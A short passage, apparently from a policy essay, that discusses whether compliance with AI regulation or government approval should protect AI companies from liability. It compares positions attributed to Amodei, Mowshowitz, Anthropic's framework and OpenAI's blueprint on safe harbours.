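Approval could also weaken liability if it gave companies that comply a defence against lawsuits. The loss of such a defence may be why some medical devices became safer once they no longer went through review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". Anthropic's June framework likewise rules out immunity or a presumption against liability for companies that comply.

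OpenAI's blueprint opposes only "blanket" safe harbours, which could leave room for narrower ones. Khan notes that the blueprint doesn't settle whether compliance would protect a developer from liability or merely count as evidence of care. Even as evidence, compliance could help a developer in court, because the developer could tell a jury that its model had passed every test the government required.
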